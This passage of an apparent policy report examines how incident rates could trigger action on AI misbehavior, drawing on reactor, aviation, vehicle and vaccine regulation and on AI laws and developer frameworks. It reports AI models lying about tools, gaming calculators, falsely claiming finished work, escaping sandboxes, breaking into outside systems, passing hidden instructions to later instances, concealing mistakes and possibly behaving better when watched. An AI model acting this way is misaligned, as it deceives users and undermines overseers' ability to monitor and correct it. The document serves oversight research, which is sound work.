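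Measuring an increase against the expected rate creates a loophole. OpenAI's simulation predicted GPT-5.4's threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, so comparing the actual rate with the prediction would have shown barely any increase. Device law partly guards against this by requiring an independent body to review the manufacturer's technical documentation for riskier devices before they go on sale. That body can object if the expected failure rate is too high. No outside body has to approve an AI developer's forecast.

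Medical devices also change more slowly than AI models. A manufacturer can sell the same insulin pump for years and compare one year with the next. But GPT-5.4 followed GPT-5.2 after about three months, so a year of observation would cover several models.

### Nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used incident rates to grade power reactors since 2000. One of its indicators counts unplanned scrams, which are sudden shutdowns of the chain reaction. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, publishes the guideline that the NRC accepts for calculating it:

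rate = unplanned scrams in the past four quarters × 7,000 ÷ critical hours in those quarters

Critical hours are those in which the reactor sustains a chain reaction. Since 7,000 hours is about 80% of a year, the result is roughly the number of scrams in a normal year of operation.

| Unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours | Band | Usual NRC response, if everything else is normal |
|---|---|---|
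| Up to 3 | Green | Routine inspections |
| Above 3, up to 6 | White | An extra inspection that checks the operator's analysis of the causes |
| Above 6, up to 25 | Yellow | A broader inspection that also looks for related problems |
| Above 25 | Red | An extensive inspection of the plant, possibly with orders to the operator |

A reactor with three scrams in 8,000 critical hours has a rate of 2.6 per 7,000 critical hours and stays green. A fourth scram raises the rate to 3.5, which is white. Reactors with fewer than 2,400 critical hours get no score, because a single scram in 1,000 hours would give a rate of 7.

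The operator reports its own count, and NRC inspectors check it. Because the bands are public and identical for every plant, nobody has to argue afterwards about whether four scrams are too many. Chance will still put some well-run plants in the white band. A reactor with a true rate of one scram per 7,000 hours will have four or more in about 2% of years. An unnecessary inspection is tolerable in those cases, but an unnecessary shutdown might not be.

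The NRC based the limit of 3 on the industry's past record, to pick out unusual plants. It based the limits of 6 and 25 on risk models, which estimate the increase in the chance of reactor core damage from extra scrams. That increase is roughly 1 in 100,000 a year at 6 scrams and 1 in 10,000 a year at 25.

An AI developer with enough past data could use it to set a limit, as the NRC did for the white band. It couldn't reproduce the higher limits, because nobody has a model that converts 259 false claims of finished work per 100,000 turns into a probability of disaster. AI incidents are also harder to count than scrams. A plant's instruments leave little doubt about whether the reactor shut down, but an AI developer could move from white to green by switching to a less sensitive monitor.

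### Aircraft

US rules for large airliners require every catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable" and forbid designs in which a single fault could cause one. In their guidance, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart, EASA, interpret "extremely improbable" as no more than about one occurrence per billion flight hours.

According to EASA, regulators derived this number from accident history. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems, which gave one such accident per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible kinds of catastrophic failure and divided the risk equally among them. The limit for each kind is therefore one per billion hours, and an aircraft with 100 kinds could still have one catastrophic failure per 10 million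 hours in total.

A manufacturer can't demonstrate such a low rate with test flights. By the rule of three, that would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure. If the world's airliners fly 70 million hours a year, they would need 43 years to fly that many. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the reliability of the parts, and the regulator reviews their analysis before it certifies the aircraft. For example, two independent control channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

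For software errors, aviation regulators require strict development and testing instead of this calculation, and they don't assign the software a probability of failure. The calculation suits a language model even less, because its developer can't list its parts and their failure rates or assume that its failures are independent.

The numbers would also be much less reassuring in a large AI service. If the illustrative service had 100 kinds of catastrophic misbehavior, each occurring once per billion turns, it would have 100 catastrophic incidents a day.

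Once an aircraft is in service, the FAA's duty to act no longer depends on a fixed rate. It orders a correction when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. The FAA can use a forecast to make that judgment, but no particular forecast requires it to act.

After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The FAA had no rule for how many expected crashes were too many. It had told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The FAA grounded the fleet three days after a second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019.

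### Vehicle defects

US law requires car manufacturers to tell owners about safety defects and fix them. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a federal appeals court had to decide how many failures make a defect. Wheels had broken on GM pickup trucks from model years 1960 to 1965, and GM blamed owners who overloaded the trucks, often with heavy camper bodies.

The court held that a part is defective if it is "subject to a significant number of failures in normal operation". Failures from ordinary aging and wear don't count, but failures from misuse do if the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen the misuse.

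The court interpreted "significant" to require more than a negligible number of failures, but it did not set a figure. It said to consider how often the part fails, how often comparable parts fail, and how important the part is to safe driving. A small number of broken wheels can therefore be enough, even if the same number of broken radios would not be. GM lost a related case in 1977 over steering parts in old Cadillacs, despite arguing that the parts tended to fail at low speeds.

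The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigates suspected defects and can order a recall. If the manufacturer refuses, the government has to prove its case in court. A manufacturer that identifies a safety defect itself has five working days to report it.

An AI developer could apply the same reasoning to each category of misbehavior. A hundred unauthorized deletions of users' files could be a significant number even if a hundred needless requests for confirmation were not. The court's view of misuse would also help, because a developer could not dismiss incidents on the grounds that users had pushed the model into them if the developer should have expected users to do so.

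Comparing a model with its competitors would be harder, because only OpenAI has published detailed production rates. The legal process is also too slow for AI models, which may be in service for only a few months. GM's trucks were at least nine years old when the court ruled.

### A vaccine pause after six cases

On 13 April 2021, US health agencies recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. They had received six reports of a rare blood clot in the brain together with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. People had received about 6.8 million doses, so the reported rate was 0.09 per 100,000 doses. With only six cases, the 95% interval ran from about 0.03 to 0.19.

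The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention acted because the cases were severe and unusually alike. Neither agency had promised to act at a particular rate. All six patients were women aged 18 to 48, and their symptoms began 6 to 13 days after the injection. Brain clots rarely occur with low platelets, and AstraZeneca's vaccine, which works in a similar way, had already produced the same combination in Europe. Doctors also needed a warning quickly, because heparin, a common treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients.

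The agencies ended the pause ten days later, although by then they knew of 15 cases in about 8 million doses. The reported rate had doubled to 0.19 per 100,000 doses, and it was about 0.7 among women aged 18 to 49. The agencies judged that the benefits still outweighed the risk if patients and doctors received a warning. By May 2022 there were 60 confirmed cases, or 0.32 per 100,000 doses, and the FDA limited the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take a different vaccine.

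The pause gave the agencies time to look for more cases and tell doctors how to treat them. It also did less damage than it would have a few months earlier, because Americans could get the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine instead. An AI developer may have a similar substitute if it can return users to the previous model.

The rate itself doesn't transfer to AI. On the illustrative service, 0.09 per 100,000 turns would be about 880 incidents a day, which could be intolerable if the AI were deleting files but trivial if it were asking needless questions. Vaccine injuries were also more likely to be noticed and reported. A patient with a brain clot is very likely to see a doctor, and US vaccine providers had to report serious cases, but a chatbot user might exchange thousands of messages and never notice the reply that misled them.

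### AI laws

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, better known as SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include:

- death or injury that results from unauthorized access to a model's weights, or from their theft or alteration
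- death or injury caused by loss of control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit it

One incident is enough in each case. A model that deceives its users doesn't qualify under the last item, however often it does so.

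Small harms also can't be added together to meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers certain kinds of dangerous conduct that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, but the harm must arise "from a single incident". At GPT-5.4's rate, the illustrative service would produce 2.6 million false claims of finished work a day. If each one cost the user $10 in wasted time, the total would pass $1 billion in 39 days, but no single incident would come near that amount.

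New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the type of harm. Developers have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach and 10 for a death. They have 15 days for other serious harm, such as harm to health or property.

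Elsewhere, the code requires developers to define tiers of risk by what a model can do, but allows them to also use "model propensities", which are its tendencies to behave in particular ways. A developer could therefore define a tier by how often its model deceives users.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the California law and the EU code, does not use this option. Its tiers for loss of control, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory, describe abilities such as reliably evading detection. It has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, although OpenAI believes monitoring after release may deal with this risk better than tests beforehand. A measured rate would be an obvious basis for a tier there.

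When OpenAI decides whether the remaining risk from a model is acceptable, it considers "the scale and probability of harm" but sets no maximum probability. Its incident procedure begins with a report from a monitor, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then decide whether the event qualifies as a safety incident and how severe it is. The procedure sets no number of minor incidents that together count as a serious one.

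### Developers' own frameworks

The companies' voluntary frameworks mainly concern what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm". OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model that reaches the "High" level in a category such as cybersecurity needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well.

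In May, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it by August, after its Astra model came close to the critical level for cybersecurity. In a statement quoted on thezvi's blog, OpenAI wrote that it needed "a broader approach" and would require stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. Such evidence could include how often a model misbehaves.

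Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also ties safeguards to capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make biological weapons. Since February 2026 it has required regular Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses how much danger remains after its safeguards. These assessments are broad judgments. For example, in its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, without giving a figure that a later incident count could exceed.

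Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. It also uses alert thresholds, but these apply to test results that show a model approaching one of those levels.

OpenAI comes closest to acting on frequency during training. Its *How we measure alignment* describes tracking how monitors' misalignment flags change as training proceeds, and using the results to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. It gives no number of flags at which a run must stop. OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model can move to the next stage, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*.

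OpenAI names safeguards, along with changing use and imperfect monitors, as an obstacle to learning from production monitoring. When a safeguard blocks an agent's action, OpenAI can't see what the agent would have done next. A developer with a rate threshold would have to decide whether blocked attempts count as incidents.

None of these laws and frameworks appears to set a rate of incidents at which a developer must act. Most are triggered by severe harm that has occurred or by a capability that could cause it. OpenAI's reporting framework of September 2026 is triggered mainly by novelty.

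| Text | Trigger | Severity, novelty or frequency? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Severity |
| New York's RAISE Act | A similar incident, with a shorter deadline | Severity |
| EU code of practice | A serious incident, or a model that reaches a risk tier | Severity; developers may add frequency to the tiers |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | A risk tier, or a safety incident ranked by severity | Severity |
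| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A High or Critical capability | Severity |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | A dangerous capability | Severity |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | A Critical Capability Level | Severity |
| OpenAI's misalignment reporting framework | A new mechanism, a meaningful change in known behavior, or a finding that challenges assumptions | Mainly novelty; a change in frequency could qualify |

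### OpenAI's misalignment reporting framework

OpenAI created its reporting framework to share evidence about misbehavior with people outside the company. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that the framework gives priority to new mechanisms, "meaningful changes in known behavior" and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. Those priorities suit a company that wants to warn other developers about problems they may soon have.

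A rate threshold would probably never have caught the behavior described in some of the first six reports. In July 2026, an unreleased model from the Astra family added instructions to its own work summaries, including one for its next instance to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found only 27 such summaries and considered the behavior extremely rare, according to Mediafax's Romanian news report *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*. One example was enough to show that a model could pass on such instructions.

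Another report describes models that used an internal software repository to exchange notes between separate training runs. According to Mediafax, OpenAI was concerned that this could undermine the assumption that training and evaluation examples are independent. Many of a developer's error estimates depend on that assumption, so the developer would want to know after a single case.

Novelty is a poor test for whether to report a problem that keeps recurring. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI knew but did not disclose it, and Reuters reported it in early September. The company later explained that the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI made that decision before the new framework,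 and it promised criteria for unauthorized activity that falls short of a security breach.

The explanation still shows that a behavior can become less novel as it becomes more frequent. If a developer publicly reports only new kinds of misbehavior, the public may hear about the first case but not about a thousand later ones.

The phrase "meaningful changes in known behavior" could cover such an increase, but OpenAI has not said how large a change must be to qualify. The threefold rise in lying about tools between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 presumably would. The 1.2-fold rise in fabricated facts is harder to classify because it is small in relative terms but would add about 546,000 incidents a day on the illustrative service. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it would compare a new model with the old one, with a forecast or with the same model a month earlier.

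A device manufacturer has to settle most of these questions in its surveillance plan, so an authority can later check whether it should have reported an increase. Outsiders can't make the same check under OpenAI's framework, because the company has published no method or expected rate. If it doesn't disclose a rising rate, it can reasonably maintain that the change wasn't meaningful.

OpenAI decides whether to publish, and its senior safety and alignment leaders choose which flagged cases to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack would have gone to the "Large Investigation" track. This track is for complex cases, especially those that involve other organizations, and is the only one without a target date.

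The most serious cases may therefore take the longest to become public, while the California law and the EU code set some of their shortest deadlines for the most serious incidents. The difference is partly justified, because a confidential warning to an authority can be brief and incomplete, but a public report needs a reliable explanation and may have to wait until a victim has repaired its systems. OpenAI's framework also doesn't replace the company's legal duties. However, a large investigation could keep users uninformed for months while the misbehavior continued.

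OpenAI cautions that the six reports don't show how often misalignment occurs, so readers can't use them to compare models or judge whether the problem is growing. The exception is GPT-5.6 Sol's instructions to hide mistakes, for which OpenAI published the share of affected summaries. This shows that the company can publish a rate when its monitors have already counted both the affected cases and the total.

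If a case meets the criteria, the framework commits OpenAI only to publishing a report. It sets no point at which the company must restrict or withdraw a model. IT-Online reports that OpenAI plans to develop more objective disclosure criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. According to the Indian Express, OpenAI is also working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government.

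## Where should the thresholds stand?

No existing law or framework sets an incident rate at which AI developers must act, so a developer that wants a rate threshold has to choose its own. It can base the threshold on the number of incidents it is willing to tolerate or on its previous model's rate. Either approach can work for common misbehavior, but nobody could measure the rate of the most serious kinds well enough to know whether the model had crossed the threshold.

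### From tolerated incidents to a rate

To set an absolute threshold, the developer divides the number of incidents it will tolerate in a period by the exposure in that period:

threshold = tolerated incidents ÷ turns

The illustrative service handles 365 billion turns a year. If its operator tolerates one incident a year of some catastrophic kind, the threshold is 1 ÷ 365 billion, or about 2.7 per trillion turns. For each threshold, the table also gives the number of turns the operator would need to check without finding an incident to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower. These numbers come from the rule of three.

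| Tolerated incidents | Threshold, per 100,000 turns | Clean turns needed | Time the service takes to handle that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a year | 0.00000027 | 1.1 trillion | 3 years |
| 1 a day | 0.0001 | 3 billion | 3 days |
| 1,000 a day | 0.1 | 3 million | 4 minutes |
| 100,000 a day | 10 | 30,000 | 3 seconds |

The operator could confirm the threshold in the first row only by reading every turn for three years without a mistake, and would have replaced the model several times by then. Even a monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless turn in a million would make 365,000 such errors a year.

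Waiting for incidents to accumulate doesn't solve the problem. If the true rate were ten times the tolerated one, the service would have an incident about every five weeks. After the first one, the operator couldn't tell from the count whether it was the one incident it tolerates each year or the first of ten. A trigger for the most serious kinds of misbehavior therefore can't depend on a measured rate. Engineers can still use the figure of 2.7 per trillion as a design target for the combined reliability of their safeguards.

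For less serious misbehavior, the operator can work out how many incidents to tolerate from a limit on total harm. Suppose it is willing to let false claims of finished work waste 1,000 hours of users' time a day, and each claim wastes six minutes. It can then tolerate 10,000 such claims a day, which is 1 per 100,000 turns if the service handles a billion turns a day. GPT-5.4's measured rate was 259 per 100,000. An operator with that model would have to cut the rate by a factor of 259 or admit that it tolerates far more wasted time than it had said.

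### Absolute limits, relative limits and caps

A relative limit compares the new model with the previous one, so the developer doesn't have to decide how much harm is acceptable. The developer can also use it immediately, since the old model's rate is already known. But rises that each stay below the limit can add up. If each model misbehaves 1.8 times as often as the one before, no model will cross a limit set at twice the previous rate, even though the fifth will misbehave more than ten times as often as the first.

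A milder version of this happened at OpenAI. In figures from Williams and colleagues, forbidden sexual content rose from 53.0 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.1 to 88.7 with GPT-5.2 and 110.2 with GPT-5.4. The rate more than doubled over two releases, but it rose by a factor of only 1.7 in the first and 1.2 in the second. A developer can catch such drift by also comparing each new model with a reference rate that stays fixed for a year or more.

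A cap limits the total number of incidents, however much people use the service. A cap of 50,000 incidents a day allows 5 per 100,000 turns on the illustrative service, but only 0.5 if use grows tenfold. A cap suits harms whose total matters to society, and it makes the developer improve its model as use grows. It can also penalize a safer service for attracting users. If a billion daily turns moved to the illustrative service from a competitor with twice its rate, there would be fewer incidents overall, but the service could exceed its cap.

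Regulators already combine percentage limits with fixed numbers. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, which count an incident as major partly by whether it affects more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients. These two limits are equal for a firm with a million clients. For a service with 1.2 billion weekly users, 10% would be 120 million people, and 100,000 people would be less than 0.01% of users. A very large AI service would therefore almost always reach the fixed number first. A limit stated only as a share of users would allow such a service to harm far more people than a small service could.

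### A doubling rule tested on past releases

If OpenAI had promised to investigate every category whose measured rate at least doubled, it would have had to investigate five of the 20 categories when GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2. The table estimates how many flagged turns produced each rate, assuming samples of 200,000 and 700,000 conversations. The intervals reflect only sampling error.

| Category | Flagged turns, GPT-5.2 | Flagged turns, GPT-5.4 | Measured rise | 95% interval for the true rise |
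|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 2 | 32 | 5.1× | 1.2× to 39× |
| Calculator hacking | 22 | 246 | 3.2× | 2.1× to 5.0× |
| Lying about tools | 130 | 1,448 | 3.2× | 2.7× to 3.8× |
| Emotional reliance | 25 | 225 | 2.5× | 1.7× to 3.9× |
| Hate | 36 | 273 | 2.2× | 1.5× to 3.1× |

Sampling error is unlikely to explain four of these alarms. The evidence for the extremism alarm is weak, because the rule tests 20 categories at once and chance would produce a gap this large in about one of every 90 comparisons even if extremism were equally common with both models. Calculator hacking and lying about tools are the only categories whose whole interval is above a factor of two.

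A doubling rule produces false alarms mostly in rare categories. With samples of these sizes, even if the true rate stayed the same, the measured rate would at least double about 29% of the time for a misbehavior that occurs once per 100,000 turns, and about 1% of the time for one that occurs ten times per 100,000. OpenAI could reduce these false alarms by requiring a minimum number of flagged turns before the rule applies, or by labeling more conversations from the old model while it is still in service.

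Williams and colleagues also published rates for nine categories of disallowed content across two earlier releases. The rule would have fired in four categories when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5 (extremism, sexual content involving minors, hate, and harassment), in none when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1, and in two for GPT-5.4. The extremism alarm for GPT-5.1 would have been based on about four flagged turns, compared with roughly none for GPT-5.

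The alarms seem worth investigating rather than dismissing as noise. They don't establish that the model caused the rise, since rates also moved while a single model was in service. For example, investigating the hate alarm for GPT-5.4 might show that its rate of 39.0 was almost the same as GPT-5.1's 38.0, so OpenAI had lost an improvement it made with GPT-5.2.

### The cost of false alarms and missed rises

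Whether five investigations per release are too many depends on what they cost and what they prevent. Let P be the probability that a rise is real, C the cost of responding, and B the harm that the response would prevent if the rise is real. Responding is worthwhile when

P × B > C, or P > C ÷ B

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, lying about tools rose by 142 per 100,000 turns, which would be 1.4 million extra incidents a day on the illustrative service. Suppose each one costs a user 10 cents in wasted time and a quick response ends the problem a month sooner. The quick response would then save users about $4.3 million, which is B. If an investigation costs $50,000, the operator should start one when it thinks the chance that the rise is real is above about 1%. If returning to the old model would cost users $3 million because it is worse at everything else, the operator should wait until it is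 about 70% sure the rise is real. The dollar figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to other costs.

A misbehavior rate can therefore justify an investigation long before it justifies a withdrawal. If a developer withdrew every model that met the doubling rule, it would have had to withdraw GPT-5.4 for a possible rise in extremism that depended on two flagged turns from the previous model. Requiring 70% confidence before investigating, however, would leave real faults in place for weeks to avoid a small expense.

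When harm can't be reversed, the operator should accept many more false alarms and choose responses that it can undo within hours. Users can recover from a wasted hour, but an operator can't compensate someone who has died, so the $4.3 million calculation would be the wrong way to think about deaths.

### Rates, single incidents and causes

People who want developers to act on misbehavior disagree about what evidence should be enough. Some would look mainly at how often a model misbehaves. Williams and colleagues don't propose a trigger, but they give the main argument for using rates, which is that a developer can state before release what rates it expects and then compare them with what users encounter. Dean Ball of OpenAI takes a similar view, calling for "careful measurement and monitoring, an engineering mentality, and transparency" in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his blog.

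Measuring rates can reveal harm that no individual case would. When lying about tools became three times as common, an employee who read one of those conversations would have seen a familiar fault and probably moved on. Rates also keep publicity from driving the response to a good model, since a screenshot that millions of people share is still one incident.

Others would act on a single incident if it is severe or new enough. OpenAI now does this in training and internal use. Its monitors escalate likely violations of critical security boundaries, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI expects staff to pause the affected activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

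The Hugging Face attack shows why waiting to measure a rate before acting can be dangerous. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its new monitoring system, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that this was more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An operator that compared weekly rates could have noticed nothing before the break-in. The replay may overstate how well the system would detect a new attack, though, because OpenAI built it with knowledge of this one.

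Acting on single incidents takes a lot of time and computing. OpenAI paused for two weeks its use of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behavior, on the latest models it meant to deploy. Help Net Security reports that the expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for concern, the attack and early evidence that the company's Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities.

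In a later case, one incident led more directly to a pause. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese news site ITHome reports. A company might reasonably accept that delay for unreleased models, but if it paused a public product after one incident, hundreds of millions of people would lose the service.

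OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, describes a monitor that can stop a single conversation when it detects a possible problem. A flag means only that someone needs to review the agent's actions. Stopping one session on weak evidence does little harm, so the developer can set a low threshold for doing so and require stronger evidence before suspending a feature for everyone.

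Mowshowitz wants developers to act on the cause of misbehavior rather than on its frequency. He was responding to OpenAI's account of the long-running model it paused after sandbox escapes. Before restoring access, OpenAI added safeguards and trained the model to remember instructions better. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

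Mowshowitz praised the pause but objected that OpenAI had mostly become better at catching the attempts, while the model still put its task ahead of its instructions. He wrote that a developer that keeps patching individual problems this way is "sitting on a time bomb". He said the right response to frequent attempts might be to abandon the training run, but conceded that this currently looks like an unreasonably high bar.

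OpenAI's account supports part of his argument. The model searched for an hour before it found a weakness in the sandbox, and OpenAI said earlier models had been less persistent and had not found one. A count of successful escapes would have been zero for those models, even if they were also willing to try. If the developer counts attempts, including those its safeguards block, the rate depends more on the model's tendencies and less on the strength of the sandbox. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also cited evidence about the models themselves. According to thezvi, he attributed the slowdown in training to unreleased models that showed "various degrees of misalignment".

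Developers often don't know what caused an incident. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) rated the evidence for 16 incidents or groups of incidents. They had high confidence that an AI agent had acted in 13 of them, but high confidence about why in only one, an academic experiment on pricing. Anthropic changed its explanation of its own cybersecurity incidents within six weeks. In July it blamed the test setup and operational mistakes more than the models' alignment, in part because the models' reasoning had described the situation as a simulation. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased.

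A developer that waited to establish the cause of misbehavior before acting would often act too late. One severe incident can justify stopping an agent within minutes, and a rise in the rate of misbehavior can justify an investigation within days. Evidence of the cause is more useful for deciding when to lift a restriction. Before restoring full access, the developer should be able to explain what went wrong and show that the model attempts the misbehavior less often.

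### How much one incident should change a belief

The value of a single incident as evidence depends on how often such incidents occur when nothing is wrong. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after the incident = odds before × (chance of an incident if the model is faulty ÷ chance of an incident if it is not)

Suppose the operator thinks there is a 1% chance (odds of 1 to 99) that a new model has a fault making some misbehavior 100 times as common. The operator then learns that at least one real incident occurred in the first week.

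| Expected incidents a week without the fault | Expected with the fault | Chance of at least one, without | Chance of at least one, with | Belief in the fault afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.0% | 63% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.5% | nearly 100% | 10% |
| 1 | 100 | 63% | nearly 100% | 1.6% |

In the first row, the incident is 64 times as likely with the fault as without it. The odds of a fault become 64 to 99, so the operator's belief in it rises from 1% to 39%. Another incident in the second week would raise it to about 98%. In the last row, an incident was likely even without the fault, so learning of one barely changes the operator's belief. A count of 100 incidents would change it a great deal, which is why common misbehavior needs a threshold based on a rate.

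The operator also has to verify the incident. Suppose that in the first row, false reports arrive on average 0.05 times a week whether or not the model is faulty. An unverified report is only about 11 times as likely if the model is faulty as if it isn't, so it raises the operator's belief that the model is faulty to 10%. Confirming that the incident is real raises that belief to 39%. The operator can therefore learn more from a few hours of checking than from weeks of additional sampling, and can keep the agent stopped in the meantime.

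These results depend on the starting belief and the size of the suspected fault. An operator that began with a 0.1% belief that a fault existed would reach only 6% after one verified incident. A new kind of misbehavior is hardest to assess this way because there is no record of how often it occurs without a fault. The operator has to guess that rate, and its staff's guesses may differ by a factor of ten.

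### Does a low rate reassure?

A low measured rate is good evidence that misbehavior is rare if the model doesn't try to hide it and the monitor can recognize it. If a billion turns contain very few false claims about tools, users seldom encounter them. There are two serious objections to concluding from a low rate that the model is safe.

A model might misbehave only when it expects to escape notice. Its measured rate of misbehavior would then be close to zero, as it would be for a model that never misbehaves. A clean record is about equally likely from either model, so by Bayes' rule it barely changes the odds between them. Ten times as many clean turns wouldn't help, because they would also be about equally likely from either model.

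Observation seems to affect what models reveal, although the evidence falls well short of showing systematic concealment. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that in follow-up experiments on Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Developers can make the same kind of comparison. If a model behaves worse when it has reason to think nobody is watching, its ordinary rate of misbehavior understates the danger. If the two rates are similar, that is only mildly reassuring, because the model may have recognized the test.

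The other objection is that a model's goals might change during deployment. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that a model with mostly benign aims could adopt dangerous ones in rare circumstances, such as an unusually ambitious task, and that those aims could then spread to other copies through shared code, memory files or the internet. Redwood considers this the most plausible near-term route to models that consistently work against their developers, but thinks it is quite unlikely for current models, which are unreliable and poor at long-term planning and stealth.

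A simple calculation shows how spread could make a past rate misleading. Let R be the average number of further copies that each affected copy influences directly. If R is below 1, each spontaneous case leads to a total of

1 ÷ (1 − R)

affected copies. The total is 2 if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9. At 1 or above, the number can keep growing until someone intervenes. A modest improvement in a model's ability to influence other copies could therefore turn a low, steady rate into a rapidly rising one. Redwood gives no figures for R, and nobody appears to have measured it.

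Redwood also expects the most serious attempts when a model has a good opportunity, since a model without one might wait. Months without an attempt would then be weak evidence of what the model will do when it first gets a good opportunity. When deployments are similar, Redwood finds it somewhat reasonable for a developer to argue that a slightly better model won't try to spread its goals because previous models never did. It finds this argument less reasonable as the models become more capable.

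A harmless behavior has already spread between agents in an experiment at Anthropic, where one Claude agent declined to invent new techniques for misaligned behavior and later agents that shared its notebook declined as well. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, the usual metrics looked normal and people noticed only after three days. Refusing that task may have been reasonable, but a worse tendency could spread in the same way. An operator should therefore record whether incidents are connected, and treat a chain of three as more alarming than three unrelated incidents.

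Both objections make a low rate weaker evidence that a model is safe, but a high rate is still just as strong evidence of a problem. A developer learns something important if its model often deceives users despite having no special reason to expect the deception to go unnoticed.

### Incentives to under-measure

A developer that sets its own threshold also controls most of the measurements. If a high rate would force it to restrict a profitable product, it has a reason to find a low one, and it can do so without falsifying anything.

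The easiest way to avoid triggering an investigation is to label fewer turns. Suppose a misbehavior normally occurs 10 times per 100,000 turns, and the operator investigates when the weekly count is so high that chance would produce it less than once in 1,000 weeks. An operator that labels 700,000 turns a week would almost certainly notice a doubling of the rate in the first week, but would have only a 24% chance if it labeled 70,000. Using a less sensitive monitor has a similar effect, since catching 60% of incidents instead of 90% lowers the measured rate by a third.

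Discovery can also be late for an innocent reason, such as limited monitoring. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that a monitor covering only 20% of samples was six weeks late in catching GPT-5.6 Sol's instructions to hide mistakes.

The developer can reverse this incentive by comparing the upper end of the uncertainty range with the threshold. If the limit is 1 incident per 100,000 turns, a sample of 70,000 turns with no incidents fails, because the true rate could be as high as 4.3 per 100,000. With 700,000 turns and still no incidents, the upper bound falls to 0.43 per 100,000 and the sample passes. The developer then has a reason to label more turns. This protects only against small samples, because a monitor that misses most incidents would still produce a low upper bound.

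Changing the denominator can also lower the rate. Suppose the operator starts counting the short titles that its model writes for saved conversations. If these add 500 million harmless turns a day to the existing billion, the rate falls by a third without making any user better off. The developer can also narrow what counts as an incident. OpenAI's decision not to disclose the German wiki takeover depended on such a definition. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that the company has acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties made them public.

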